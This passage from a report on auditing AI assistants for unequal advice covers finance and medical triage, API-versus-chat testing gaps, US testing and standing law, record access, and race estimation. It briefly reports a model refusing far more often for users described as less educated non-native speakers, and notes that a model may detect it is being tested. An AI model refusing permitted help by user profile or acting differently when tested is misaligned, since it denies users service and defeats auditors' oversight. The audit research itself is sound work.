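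The best-known result on education concerns stated traits, not users' own writing. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all answered questions about common misconceptions less accurately when a biography described the user as less educated or a non-native speaker of English. The drop was smaller on science questions, and for GPT-4 it was not significant. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the biography described a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The questions were identical, so these differences came from how the models responded to the biographies. A language model wrote most of the biographies, which were sometimes caricatures, and all three models tested are long out of date.

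Zhou and colleagues tested wording more directly in September 2026. They had a model translate real Chinese requests into English, each at different levels of vocabulary, grammar, spelling, organisation and development of ideas. The 34 models they tested mostly did not copy misspellings into their replies, but poorly organised requests with a limited vocabulary got replies with the same weaknesses. When a request scored one point higher on a four-point scale for one of these skills, the quality of the reply rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5.

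Each of those effects is small, but a writer who struggles with one skill often struggles with several. The tasks involved writing, such as drafting a message, so the effects on mortgage or medical advice may be larger or smaller. The study also scored only the first reply. A less fluent customer might get an equally good answer after sending more messages, but Zhou and colleagues count that extra effort as a disadvantage in itself.

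An assistant may also simplify an answer until it is no longer useful. *MIRA* (2026), a test of medical answers in two languages, examines whether questions whose wording suggests low health literacy get replies without the details a patient needs to make a decision, such as thresholds and timelines. "See a doctor if it gets worse" is easier to read than "go to hospital if your temperature passes 39°C", but much less helpful because it leaves out the temperature at which the patient should act.

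### Typing errors and tone in medical messages

In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues changed the style of cancer patients' messages and health questions from Reddit without intending to change any medical fact. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model then answered them. The table shows how often the advice on whether to manage the problem at home changed, beyond the noise floor.

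| Change to the message | Advice changed | Patient wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic, colourful language | 12.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Typing errors | 7.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 points | 3.1 points |
| All lower case | 6.0 points | 4.6 points |

Typing errors did less harm than dramatic language, which patients in pain might well use. Some changes also affected women more. With extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. A language model wrote the dramatic and uncertain versions, so it may have accidentally altered some medical details. It did not add the typing errors, spaces or lower case.

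These models are old, but later tests found the same weakness. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) and *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) both found that irrelevant changes in gender and tone or style affected models' recommendations more than clinicians'. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, models came close to physicians on the original cases, so a test without these changes would have made them look nearly ready for use with patients.

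Script can matter as well. *Script Gap* (2025) found that models triaged real messages to a maternal health organisation in India less accurately when the messages were in the Roman alphabet instead of the language's own script. It estimates that this could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at that organisation alone.

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in three voices. One sounded like a clinician, one like a patient under financial strain, and one like a patient who described symptoms through family, tradition and metaphor. Twelve small and medium-sized open models answered 63.5% of the questions correctly in the clinician's voice, but 54.6% and 53.1% in the two patients' voices.

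In one case, the clinician's version said the patient had no hallucinations. The patient's version said "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and most of the models then chose a form of dementia known for causing hallucinations. The patients' versions were more than twice as long and often added details, so the patient's voice may not explain the whole gap. But the gap was about as large in the shorter retellings, and it remained when the patient's account included the entire original text.

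### What a deployer can do about wording

Telling a model to ignore a customer's style does little. In tests by Singh and colleagues, this instruction removed 14% of the gap. Neplenbroek and colleagues told models not to base advice on any characteristic of the user, and this worked only for political questions.

Changing the text that the model answers from worked better. Singh and colleagues had each model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical summary, then answer from the summary alone. This halved the gap and raised accuracy for the patients' voices by 3.9 points, although the rewriting sometimes invented plausible details. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that reduced differences linked to users' stated or implied identity by an average of 66.3% across four benchmarks.

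Neither remedy helps when the customer leaves out an important fact, because a summary can't include what the customer never wrote.

### Who is responsible for what a customer leaves out

Choukhmane and colleagues note that companies and regulators will have to decide whether advice should mirror, amplify or reduce the differences in what people ask. On a narrow view, a deployer is responsible only if its assistant answers the same words differently for different customers, because it can't know what customers don't say and shouldn't assume that a woman who asks about safe savings really wants stocks. On a broader view, a good adviser asks about what the customer has left out, and a company that offers advice is responsible for doing the same.

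Suppose Rosa writes "How much can I borrow on 68k a year?" She has never owned a home, but she doesn't say so because she doesn't know it matters. Claire writes that she is a first-time buyer because her sister used the lender's cheaper programme, and only Claire is told about the programme. The lender has done nothing wrong on the narrow view that customers who write the same words should get the same answer, but Rosa could only have known what to write if she already had the information she needed from the lender. The lender knows its own eligibility rules, and a loan officer could have solved the problem by asking "Have you owned a home before?"

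The narrow view looks even worse in triage. Someone who has bumped their head may ask about a mild headache without mentioning that they take a blood thinner, which makes bleeding in the brain more likely. An assistant that reassures everyone who sends that message puts some of them in danger, even though it treats them all equally.

The broader view needs a limit, because a customer who faces twenty questions may give up, and some questions are intrusive. A reasonable rule would be for the assistant to ask when the answer is easy to give and could change the advice, and when the company has reason to know that it could but the customer may not. Rosa's case and the head injury both meet that standard. The assistant could also cover the missing fact without asking, by saying, "If you've never owned a home, you may qualify for a lower rate."

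The broader view is more convincing for facts like these, while the narrow view is stronger for preferences, where the customer knows best. Even then, asking when a saver needs the money would help show whether they want safety or have never heard of the alternatives.

But more facts don't always lead to better advice. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 gave similar advice when they added a full set of financial figures to people's own messages. A structured request that also told the model to act as a professional adviser trained in lifetime planning did help, for example by reducing the fall in spending after a job loss. Customers are unlikely to write that instruction, but a deployer can include it for everyone.

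### Measuring whether the assistant asks

An auditor can use the product's eligibility rules or a clinical guideline to list the facts that would change the advice. For each fact, the auditor writes one opening message that includes it and one that omits it. A tester, or a second model with a fixed script, then continues the conversation and reveals the missing fact only if the assistant asks.

Suppose the assistant mentions the cheaper programme in 92% of conversations when the customer says she has never owned a home. When she leaves this out, it mentions the programme in 30%. If the assistant never asks, a difference in how often two groups volunteer the fact becomes a difference in the advice they get:

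gap in advice = (difference in how often the groups state the fact) × (mention rate when stated − mention rate when omitted)

If 60% of one group state the fact and 40% of the other do, the gap is 0.20 × 62, or 12.4 percentage points. If the deployer then changes the instructions so that the assistant often asks about it, and the programme comes up in 71% of the conversations that begin without the fact, the gap falls to 0.20 × 21, or 4.2 points, even though customers write exactly as before. This calculation is valid only if the groups' messages differ solely in whether they include the fact, so the auditor should check the result with real opening messages from both groups.

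The auditor also needs scenarios in which the fact makes no difference. Otherwise an assistant that asks every customer a dozen questions would get a perfect score. The auditor should also compare how often the assistant asks each group the useful question, because it could ask Claire more often than Rosa even when both leave out the same fact.

Asking a question is only useful if the assistant acts on the answer. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tests this in triage by giving a model the patient's information in stages and checking whether its advice changes appropriately. Because the model receives the information whether or not it asks, it could do well on this test and still never ask about the blood thinner.

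## What outside testers can reach

In most of the audits described so far, testers questioned a model through its API (application programming interface), which lets software send text to the model and collect the reply. Anyone can buy API access, and an auditor can use it to send thousands of questions a day. But Rosa typed her question into a lender's chat window, where the same model may answer differently. A tester who wants to see what customers see has to use that window, and logins, contracts and computer-crime law can limit such testing.

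### How the API differs from the live product

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the ordinary chat page. They took the questions from nine standard tests and asked each one five times by each route. The API answers scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average.

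Testing through the API instead of the chat page can reverse a comparison between two models. On a test of social stereotypes, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% against 91.5%) but lower on the chat page (90.8% against 93.9%). The researchers used only 200 questions from that test, so chance may explain part of the reversal. Still, a hospital that relied on API scores to choose the less biased model could have picked the one that did worse on the chat page.

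The chat pages were also less consistent than the API. When GPT-5.4 Thinking answered the same question twice, only one of the two answers was right 3.5% of the time through the API and 9.1% of the time on the chat page. An auditor who measured this inconsistency only through the API could therefore mistake ordinary variation on the chat page for an effect of the customer's name.

Companies add hidden instructions to their chat products, and versions of some have leaked or circulated publicly. Wang and colleagues added these to their API requests. The answers became about as inconsistent as those on the chat page, but the average size of the accuracy gap, ignoring its direction, only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The researchers could not confirm that the API and the chat page used the same model. If they used different models, that is another reason not to treat an API test as a test of the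 product.

Health answers differ by route too. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent 50 real patients' questions to OpenAI's models three times by each route. The table shows how often the replies included a request for more information from the patient.

| Model | API | ChatGPT | ChatGPT's health feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 54% | 76% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 52% | Not tested |

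An auditor who used the API to measure how often ChatGPT asks patients about missing facts would have underestimated the rate for one model and overestimated it for the next. The diagnoses, tests and levels of care in the replies varied much less. They differed only slightly more between access routes than between repeated runs through the same route, so auditing medical content through the API is probably safer than auditing questions or tone.

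Pu and colleagues ran their tests without memory or medical records. Outsiders can't reproduce either at scale, and both could widen the differences.

A live product can also change while the API stays the same. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far models endorsed pseudoscience. In November 2025, the fast version of Grok 4.1 scored about 75 through the API and 72 on the web. Three months later, the API score was still 75, but the web score had fallen to nearly zero. The change helped users, but an auditor testing only the API would have missed it, and would also have missed a harmful change.

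All of these comparisons used the model makers' own chatbots. A lender that builds its own assistant may buy the model through the API, in which case ChatGPT's hidden instructions would not affect its customers. The lender then adds instructions, documents and account data that outsiders can't see. A lender's app inside ChatGPT may have both ChatGPT's hidden instructions and the lender's additions. Nobody has measured how much a typical lender's assistant differs from the model it uses, and the difference probably varies a lot between lenders.

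Researchers have tested at least one company's customer assistant directly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that Harvey and colleagues audited Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, for dialect bias and compared it with a replica they had built on an OpenAI model. Such a replica makes it easier for an auditor to form hypotheses, but the evidence for a claim about the company still has to come from the company's own product.

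### Getting into the assistant

The chat window on a lender's public website is the easiest version of an assistant to test, because anyone can open it. The version with access to a customer's income, balances and mortgage requires a login. US banks must verify the identity of anyone who opens an account, so testers would need false documents for an invented customer, and using those is a crime. Even if they opened an account, the invented customer would have no credit file or salary payments for the assistant to use.

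Usage limits slow testers down. Wang and colleagues used 11 accounts, asked at most 150 questions every three hours, and took a two-hour break whenever they hit a company's limit. At that pace, the 2,000 opening messages in the audit of 1,000 mortgage scenarios described earlier would take about 40 hours. Repeating messages to measure the noise floor and sending follow-ups to see whether the assistant asks the right questions could extend that to weeks.

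An assistant may also pass the conversation to a member of staff. The tester then learns about an employee's advice instead of the software's, and takes up time that a real customer needed. An auditor should record the handoff as a test result and then end the conversation. The handoff is worth recording because an assistant might transfer Claire to staff more readily than Rosa.

In a hospital, the same handoff could delay care. If a tester types "crushing chest pain" into a patient portal, the software might alert a nurse or book a virtual visit. Outsiders should not run such tests on a live triage service without the hospital's agreement. The hospital could instead provide a copy of the assistant that isn't connected to staff or appointments.

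### Stopping at the enquiry

Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly make a false statement to influence a bank or mortgage lender's decision on a loan. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the law covers false statements but not statements that are merely misleading. The ruling doesn't help a tester who invents an income, because an invented income is a false statement.

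Testers can avoid this law by never applying for a loan. The CFPB's testers at BancorpSouth asked what they could borrow and left. With an assistant, a tester can ask what someone on a given income could borrow, and stop when the assistant asks for a Social Security number or permission to check credit. The line between an enquiry and an application is less clear than in a branch, because if the assistant turns the customer down, the enquiry may already count as an application. A tester who wanted only information has a good argument that she wasn't trying to influence a loan decision, but it would be safer not to rely on it.

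Real customers who agree to take part can test more because their accounts and credit files are genuine, but no two of them match. Suppose 300 Hispanic and 300 white customers, all eligible for the cheaper programme, ask their lender the same question from their own accounts, and the assistant mentions the programme to 70% of the first group and 80% of the second. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the groups may also differ in income, savings or what the assistant has stored about them, so the auditor has to adjust for those differences.

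A volunteer can also ask the same question twice from one account, once with the words "first-time buyer" and once without. This keeps the account data fixed and tests only the wording, provided the assistant doesn't remember the first conversation. Transcripts may contain balances or diagnoses, so the auditor needs the volunteers' informed consent and should remove private details before publishing anything.

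### Keeping evidence that will survive a challenge

An auditor can run both tests in a pair almost at once, so that an update between them can't explain a difference in the results. Wang and colleagues opened every session, selected the right model and typed the question in each, and then submitted all the questions within seconds.

If Claire always uses one account and Rosa another, the company can still say that the accounts caused the difference, because companies often test two versions of a product on different users. If the name appears only in the message, the auditor should send each woman's questions from every account equally often, but if the name is part of the account, the auditor needs several accounts for each identity.

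The auditor should keep:

- the plan, with its date, the exact messages and the rule for when to stop
- the time of each message, and the account, device, location and settings behind it
- the whole conversation as the customer would see it, including menus, disclaimers and handoffs
- every failed or abandoned run, with the reason

The auditor needs a record of the failed runs because a company will ask whether the auditor kept only the pairs that looked bad. A hash is a short code computed from a file. If the auditor gives the hash to someone independent on the day of the test, later edits to the file can be detected. Someone who ran the test should also be ready to explain in court how it worked.

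Outside testers may be unable to collect this evidence later, because a chat service can stop offering the model. Pu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on the chat page in April 2026, and by August ChatGPT no longer offered that model.

### Contracts and computer-access law

A website's terms of service may forbid automated use, false information or attempts to probe the system, whereas a tester who walks into a bank agrees to no such terms. If a tester breaks them, the company may close the account and sue for breach of contract. A slow test that harms no one would probably cause little loss for the company to recover, so the more immediate problem is losing the account, which can end the audit halfway.

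The more serious legal fear has been the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, which makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorized access, and lets some victims sue. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), two computer scientists planned to create fictitious job seekers to test whether hiring websites ranked people by race or sex, knowing this would break the sites' terms. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that breaking a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under the CFAA. To violate the law, a tester would have to bypass a barrier that checks who the user is, such as a password. Logging in with a password created for the test account doesn't count as bypassing one.

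*Sandvig* helps someone testing a public chat window more than someone testing a bank's logged-in assistant. One of the researchers had earlier used borrowed business details to pass a site's checks, and the court declined to decide whether that would be lawful. It also left open civil liability and the effect of a letter ordering a tester to stop. The ACLU of D.C., which represented the researchers, cautions that the ruling is one judge's opinion.

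A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a police officer who looked up a number plate for an improper purpose. The Court held that the question under the CFAA is whether the "gates" to a computer or an area within it are up or down for that user, whatever the user's purpose. It observed that the government's broader reading would make millions of people criminals, and cited a brief about online civil-rights testing. But it did not settle whether only a technical barrier can close a gate. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* explains that terms of service or a letter might also do so.

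#### Letters to stop, and software that acts for a customer

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a company could bar a business from logging in to users' accounts even if the users had consented. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that access became unauthorised once Facebook sent a letter telling the business to stop. An auditor who logs in to volunteers' bank accounts could face the same problem, because the volunteers' permission may not be enough if the bank objects.

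A 2026 Ninth Circuit decision makes one way of testing safer. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose browser includes an AI agent that shops on Amazon from the user's account. In March a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, and in August the Ninth Circuit set that order aside. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the court called the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's site because the user's browser contacted it.

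A volunteer who runs testing software on her own computer is more like Perplexity's users than is an auditor who logs in from a university server. But the ruling concerned a preliminary order, and the court said the outcome might differ for a developer with more control over its agent. The court also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. Later in August, Amazon asked a larger panel of judges to rehear the case, as Mealey's reported.

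A company generally needs at least $5,000 in losses to sue under the CFAA, but this threshold gives testers little protection. *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA ‘Loss’ Beyond Technological Harm*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that in *Moxie v. Nielsen* the Tenth Circuit accepted that the cost of investigating unauthorised access could count as a loss. A bank that hires forensic specialists could spend $5,000 in a day or two.

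Slowly testing a public chat window probably carries a low risk of prosecution. The risk rises if testers use false details to pass identity checks or continue after the company tells them to stop.

### Promises not to sue

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). But testing whether an assistant tells some customers and not others about a cheaper loan is not clearly security research. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting software flaws, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

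In February 2025, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major model developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and that companies' policies often discouraged it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* describes researchers who fear losing their accounts or losing their chance of a job at the companies they test.

In January, HackerOne (2026) launched a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else sues them. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so a model developer's promise would not protect someone testing a lender's assistant. The lender would have to adopt the safe harbour itself and state that unequal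 advice counts as a flaw worth reporting.

Companies' own research policies can be narrower. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's disclosure policy covers testing done solely to find a reportable vulnerability and asks researchers to coordinate with the company before publishing. OpenAI selects outside testers and commissions their work. These arrangements work better for finding security holes than for auditing a company that may not want the results known.

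### Whether a tester can sue

Permission to run a test doesn't give the tester a right to sue over the result. Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy.

In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a landlord's agents told a Black tester that no flats were available and told a white tester that some were. The Supreme Court held that the Black tester could sue even though she never meant to rent, because the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available housing. The white tester had no such claim, having been told the truth. The Court also let a fair housing group sue because the false information had impaired its counselling and referral service.

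Two later rulings weakened the legal basis for this decision without overruling it. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) involved a credit bureau that had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists. Only those whose reports had reached another company could sue for that error, because a plaintiff must show concrete harm, not just a broken statute. Cole (2022), in *A Standoff*, describes this line of cases as at odds with *Havens*.

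Fair housing organizations and testers (2023) told the Supreme Court that discrimination injures a tester's dignity as much as anyone else's. The Court had agreed that year to hear a tester's case, *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer*, but dismissed it as moot without deciding the point.

The second ruling, *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), has hurt fair housing groups more. The Supreme Court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying to investigate and oppose something. Appeals courts have since applied this to groups that test for discrimination or fight it:

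- In *Fair Housing Center of Metropolitan Detroit v. Singh Senior Living* (2025), the Sixth Circuit held that spending money on testing was not enough. It sent the case back so that the group could try to show interference with its core activities.
- In *CFHC v. CoreLogic* (2026), the Second Circuit held that a fair housing centre could not challenge software that screens tenants. The centre had diverted resources to the problem, which Justia summarises as no concrete injury.
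- In April 2026 the full Fifth Circuit read *Havens* narrowly in an immigration case, according to 600 Camp's *Organizational Injury Standing*.

The Fifth Circuit had already dismissed a case by a Louisiana group that had spent years sending testers to one apartment complex.

Individuals are in a better position to sue than organisations. In 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee refused to apply the limits on organisations to a man suing under the Fair Housing Act over his own treatment.

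#### Test accounts run by software

No court appears to have decided whether a test account run by software can suffer an injury, but the answer is probably no. If a program sends 1,000 questions as Rosa, no Hispanic woman has received worse advice because of who she is. The researcher who owns the program has lost only time and money, the kind of loss that the court in *Alliance* refused to count as an injury.

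A real Hispanic tester who types the question under her own name and reads the incomplete reply is much closer to the tester in *Havens*. She still has to show that the law gives her a right to the missing information, because *Havens* concerned a false statement that no housing was available, which is a different wrong from leaving out a cheaper loan. She would also have to count as an applicant under ECOA.

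A housing group would have a stronger case if its counsellors used the lender's assistant to advise clients and passed on incomplete answers. That would interfere with the counselling itself, as in *Havens*. Some state courts have looser rules on standing, and regulators don't need to have been customers.

An audit by software can still matter in court, but someone first has to find a real customer with standing to bring the claim. That customer can then use the audit to show that her experience was part of a pattern.

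### Access under European law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks, including threats to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. Detailed rules for requesting non-public data took effect in October 2025. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT to this group as a very large online search engine. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the compliance deadline as the end of December 2026, while Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) gives it as January 2027.

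It is too early to know what researchers will get. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a bank's or hospital's own assistant will almost never reach it. It is unclear whether the rules extend to a lender's app inside ChatGPT.

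### What each investigator can obtain

| Investigator | What they can usually obtain | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist | Answers from public chat windows, and conversations that readers choose to share | Terms of service, and no right to see settings or records |
| Academic | The same, plus large API tests, company research programmes and, in the EU, possible access to ChatGPT data | Ethics approval, funding, and companies' power to close accounts |
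| Plaintiff | Her own conversations at first, and the company's documents if the case gets far enough | Standing, cost, and the need to suspect discrimination before suing |
| Contracted auditor | The deployer's instructions, documents and a test copy of the assistant | A contract that may restrict the questions or the publication of results |
| Regulator | Records it can demand by law, and its own testers | Its legal powers, staff and willingness to bring such cases |

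The contracted auditor has the best chance of finding the cause of a gap, but depends on the company for access and payment. A journalist sees far less but can publish without the company's approval. Combining the two would help, because outsiders could send unannounced questions to the live assistant and compare the answers with those in the contracted audit. Compulsory access to a company's logs would reveal more than any of these tests.

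### Why companies limit access

Privacy is a weak reason to forbid outsiders from testing an assistant with invented customers, because those conversations contain no real person's secrets. Customers do tell assistants about their debts, illnesses and divorces, so privacy is the strongest reason to keep outsiders away from real conversations.

Companies also need to stop fraudsters, who use automated accounts to probe for weaknesses much as auditors do. Registered test accounts with a fixed limit would let a company tell the two apart. But the company could then give those accounts better answers, and the model itself may detect a test. Auditors therefore still have to run some tests unannounced, slowly enough not to burden the service.

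A lender may regard its assistant's instructions and its method of choosing products as trade secrets. An outside tester can compare what Claire and Rosa are offered without seeing these secrets, because the lender already shows the assistant's answers to anyone who asks. An auditor who wants to find the cause of a difference in offers needs the instructions, but can sign a confidentiality agreement that still allows the auditor to publish the difference.

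Pu and colleagues want regulators to require developers of consumer health AI to give researchers an API that reproduces what consumers get. Lenders and hospitals could similarly offer a copy of their assistant with complete credit files or medical records for invented customers. Testers would then not need to submit false loan applications or take up nurses' time. The copy would be useful only if it matched the live product, so testers would need to check by sending some of the same questions to both on the same day.

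## Evidence from the company's own records

Outside testers can show that a lender's assistant gives Claire and Rosa different answers, but an investigator needs the lender's own records to find out how many real customers got Rosa's answer and what it cost them.

The most useful record is the complete text the model received at each turn, including the lender's instructions and any retrieved documents. If the lender kept only the conversation, the investigator has to reconstruct the rest from other records.

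| Record | What it could show in Rosa's case |
|---|---|
| Conversation logs | How many eligible customers never heard about the cheaper programme |
| Instructions and model versions, with dates | Whether the omissions began when the lender changed something |
| Retrieved documents | Whether the model received the programme's page and left it out, or never received it |
| Internal fairness tests | Whether the lender knew about the gap |
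| Complaints | Whether any customer had warned the lender |
| Later applications and loans | Whether customers who didn't hear about the programme paid more |

### Who can demand the records

Bank examiners have the easiest access, because they can inspect a lender's records without suspecting wrongdoing. The CFPB can examine banks with more than $10 billion in assets and nonbank mortgage lenders of any size. Other federal and state agencies examine the rest. Examiners' findings are confidential, so Rosa would probably never learn of them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners in 2025 to stop looking for disparate impact.

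State insurance commissioners have similar powers over insurers. A hospital that takes federal money must give the Department of Health and Human Services access to records relevant to its compliance with civil rights law.

State attorneys general often start with a civil investigative demand, which orders a company to produce documents before anyone has filed a lawsuit. They can't use one against a national bank, because the Supreme Court held in *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009) that a state may sue a national bank to enforce fair-lending law but may not demand the bank's records on the state's own authority.

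A private plaintiff gets records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents if the cost is proportionate to the case. Rosa would usually reach that stage only after a judge had refused to dismiss her claim, so she would need good evidence before she could see the company's records, which are the best evidence. An outside audit could provide that initial evidence.

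### Deleted logs, privileged tests and private chats

Regulation B requires lenders to keep consumer loan applications for 25 months after telling applicants the decision. It doesn't generally require them to keep enquiries, so a lender could delete Rosa's chat within weeks, even though she has five years to sue under ECOA. A company must stop deleting relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so Rosa's lawyer should write to the lender early and list the records to preserve. If Rosa used the lender's app inside ChatGPT, the lawyer should write to OpenAI too, because the lender may have received only part of the conversation.

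Regulation B gives a lender a privilege to keep the results of its own fairness tests secret, provided that it corrects any likely violations. The privilege covers tests that create new information, such as a paired test with invented customers, but not an analysis of existing loan files. Rerunning real customers' questions falls somewhere between the two. Even when the privilege applies, an investigator can ask whether the lender ran a test, when, and by what method. Lawyers' advice about the results may also be privileged, but sending the logs to a lawyer doesn't make them privileged.

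Privacy usually limits how a company hands over conversations more than whether it does. In a copyright case that the *New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Conversations are harder to anonymise for a fairness audit, because the investigator needs to know or estimate each customer's race or sex. The company could add those estimates before deleting names and addresses.

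### Replaying a logged conversation

An auditor with the logs can rerun real customers' questions with only the name changed. This is called replay, and it works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of opening messages on one subject, such as how much the customer can borrow.
2. Restore the version of the assistant that answered them, with the same model, instructions and documents.
3. Run each message several times under the original name. If the new answers differ from the logged ones by more than the noise floor, the auditor hasn't restored the right version.
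4. Run the message several times under names from each group, and compare the answers as in any other paired test.

Replay usually stops at the first answer. A customer's second message responds to the first reply, so if that reply changes, the rest of the logged conversation no longer fits.

Unlike invented scenarios, logged questions come in real customers' words and in their real proportions. The auditor can also replay these questions and compare the results with what customers originally received. Suppose a lender's logs show that the assistant mentioned the cheaper programme to 67% of eligible white customers and 55% of eligible Hispanic customers. If changing only the name in the replay moves the rate by 3 points, the other 9 points must come from something else that differs between the groups, such as their wording or account data.

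### OpenAI's study of its own users' chats

OpenAI's researchers ran the first large study of this kind, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. They sorted about 11.4 million real prompts by subject and kept 1.1 million for analysis, covering 66 common tasks such as writing a CV or identifying symptoms. Six OpenAI models then wrote new answers to prompts from this collection as though the user had a different name. The researchers supplied the name through ChatGPT's memory or a short profile such as "My name is Ashley".

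GPT-4o compared the answers in pairs and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype. At first the prompt stated the gender of the user who had received each answer, and GPT-4o rated nearly any difference as harmful, even when the researchers swapped the genders. They fixed this by leaving out the genders and having GPT-4o decide which answer would stereotypically go to whom. They also subtracted the number of pairs that reversed the stereotype from the number that matched it, so that chance differences would cancel out.

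Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 pairs from random chats for every model. The rate was highest when users asked for a story, exceeding 2% for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other models averaged below 1% on every task. GPT-4o mini's stereotype rate was about twice as high when it got the name from memory instead of a profile, so an auditor should insert the name the way the real product does. Models that had not yet gone through the last stage of training showed roughly 3 to 12 times as much bias, which is some evidence that the method can detect bias.

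#### What the study found about quality

The judge also scored answers from GPT-4o mini for accuracy, completeness and other qualities, and found no significant differences by gender or race. This result is the closest to Rosa's problem, but it is only modestly reassuring because the scores were averages over random chats and none of the study's nine subject areas was personal finance. A general judge also can't detect that an answer leaves out a lender's programme unless somebody gives it the programme's rules.

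A separate search for recurring differences found that answers to women tended to use simpler language, while answers to men tended to include more context. The judge chose the man's answer as the one with more context in 51.4% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. Human raters often disagreed with the judge about features like these, and the researchers call this part a proof of concept. Still, Rosa lost money because of missing context, and a lender could run the same search on mortgage questions alone.

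The judge was least reliable for Hispanic users. Its stereotype ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for Black and white users, and 0.34 for Hispanic and white users. The study covered only English prompts, and outsiders can't reproduce it because the chats are private. OpenAI had the model read the private chats and showed human raters only public ones. It also added internal evaluations to track these biases.

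### Estimating race when nobody recorded it

The auditor chooses the names in a replay, but comparing the answers or loans that real customers received requires knowing which group each customer belongs to, and most lenders don't know. Lenders must collect race and ethnicity on most mortgage applications, but ECOA's rules generally stop them from asking on other loans (CFPB, 2014). A mortgage lender also won't have asked someone who only enquired, as Rosa did.

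Analysts therefore estimate race from the customer's surname and address. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses census data and this formula:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The last term is the share of a racial group's national population that lives in the area, not the area's racial make-up. The symbol ∝ means the analyst must scale the results to add up to 100%. The example below uses invented figures and, for simplicity, only two groups.

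| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with this surname | 60% | 40% |
| Share of the group's national population living in this area | 0.001% | 0.004% |
| Product | 0.0006% | 0.0016% |
| Estimated probability | 27% | 73% |

The surname alone suggests that the customer is white, but the address makes it more likely that the customer is Black. The formula assumes that people of the same race are equally likely to live in the area, whatever their surname.

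Zhang (2018), in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*, compared the predictions of several such methods with the race that mortgage applicants had reported, and BISG was the most accurate. But in small-business lending, *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors* found that BISG made large errors for Black Americans. These errors made racial gaps in loan approval look 43% smaller than they were, so a real gap of 10 percentage points would look like 5.7.

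Gaps shrink because each estimated group contains people from the other one. If misclassified customers get the same treatment as the rest of their true group, then

measured gap = true gap × (share of the "Black" group who are Black − share of the "white" group who are Black)

With shares of 70% and 5%, a true gap of 10 points would measure 6.5.

Mistakes about customers' race can also inflate a gap, because they depend on where customers live. A Black customer in a wealthy, mostly white suburb is likely to count as white, and a white customer in a mostly Black neighbourhood may count as Black. If the assistant gives worse advice to people from poorer neighbourhoods, both mistakes will make the racial gap look larger than it is.

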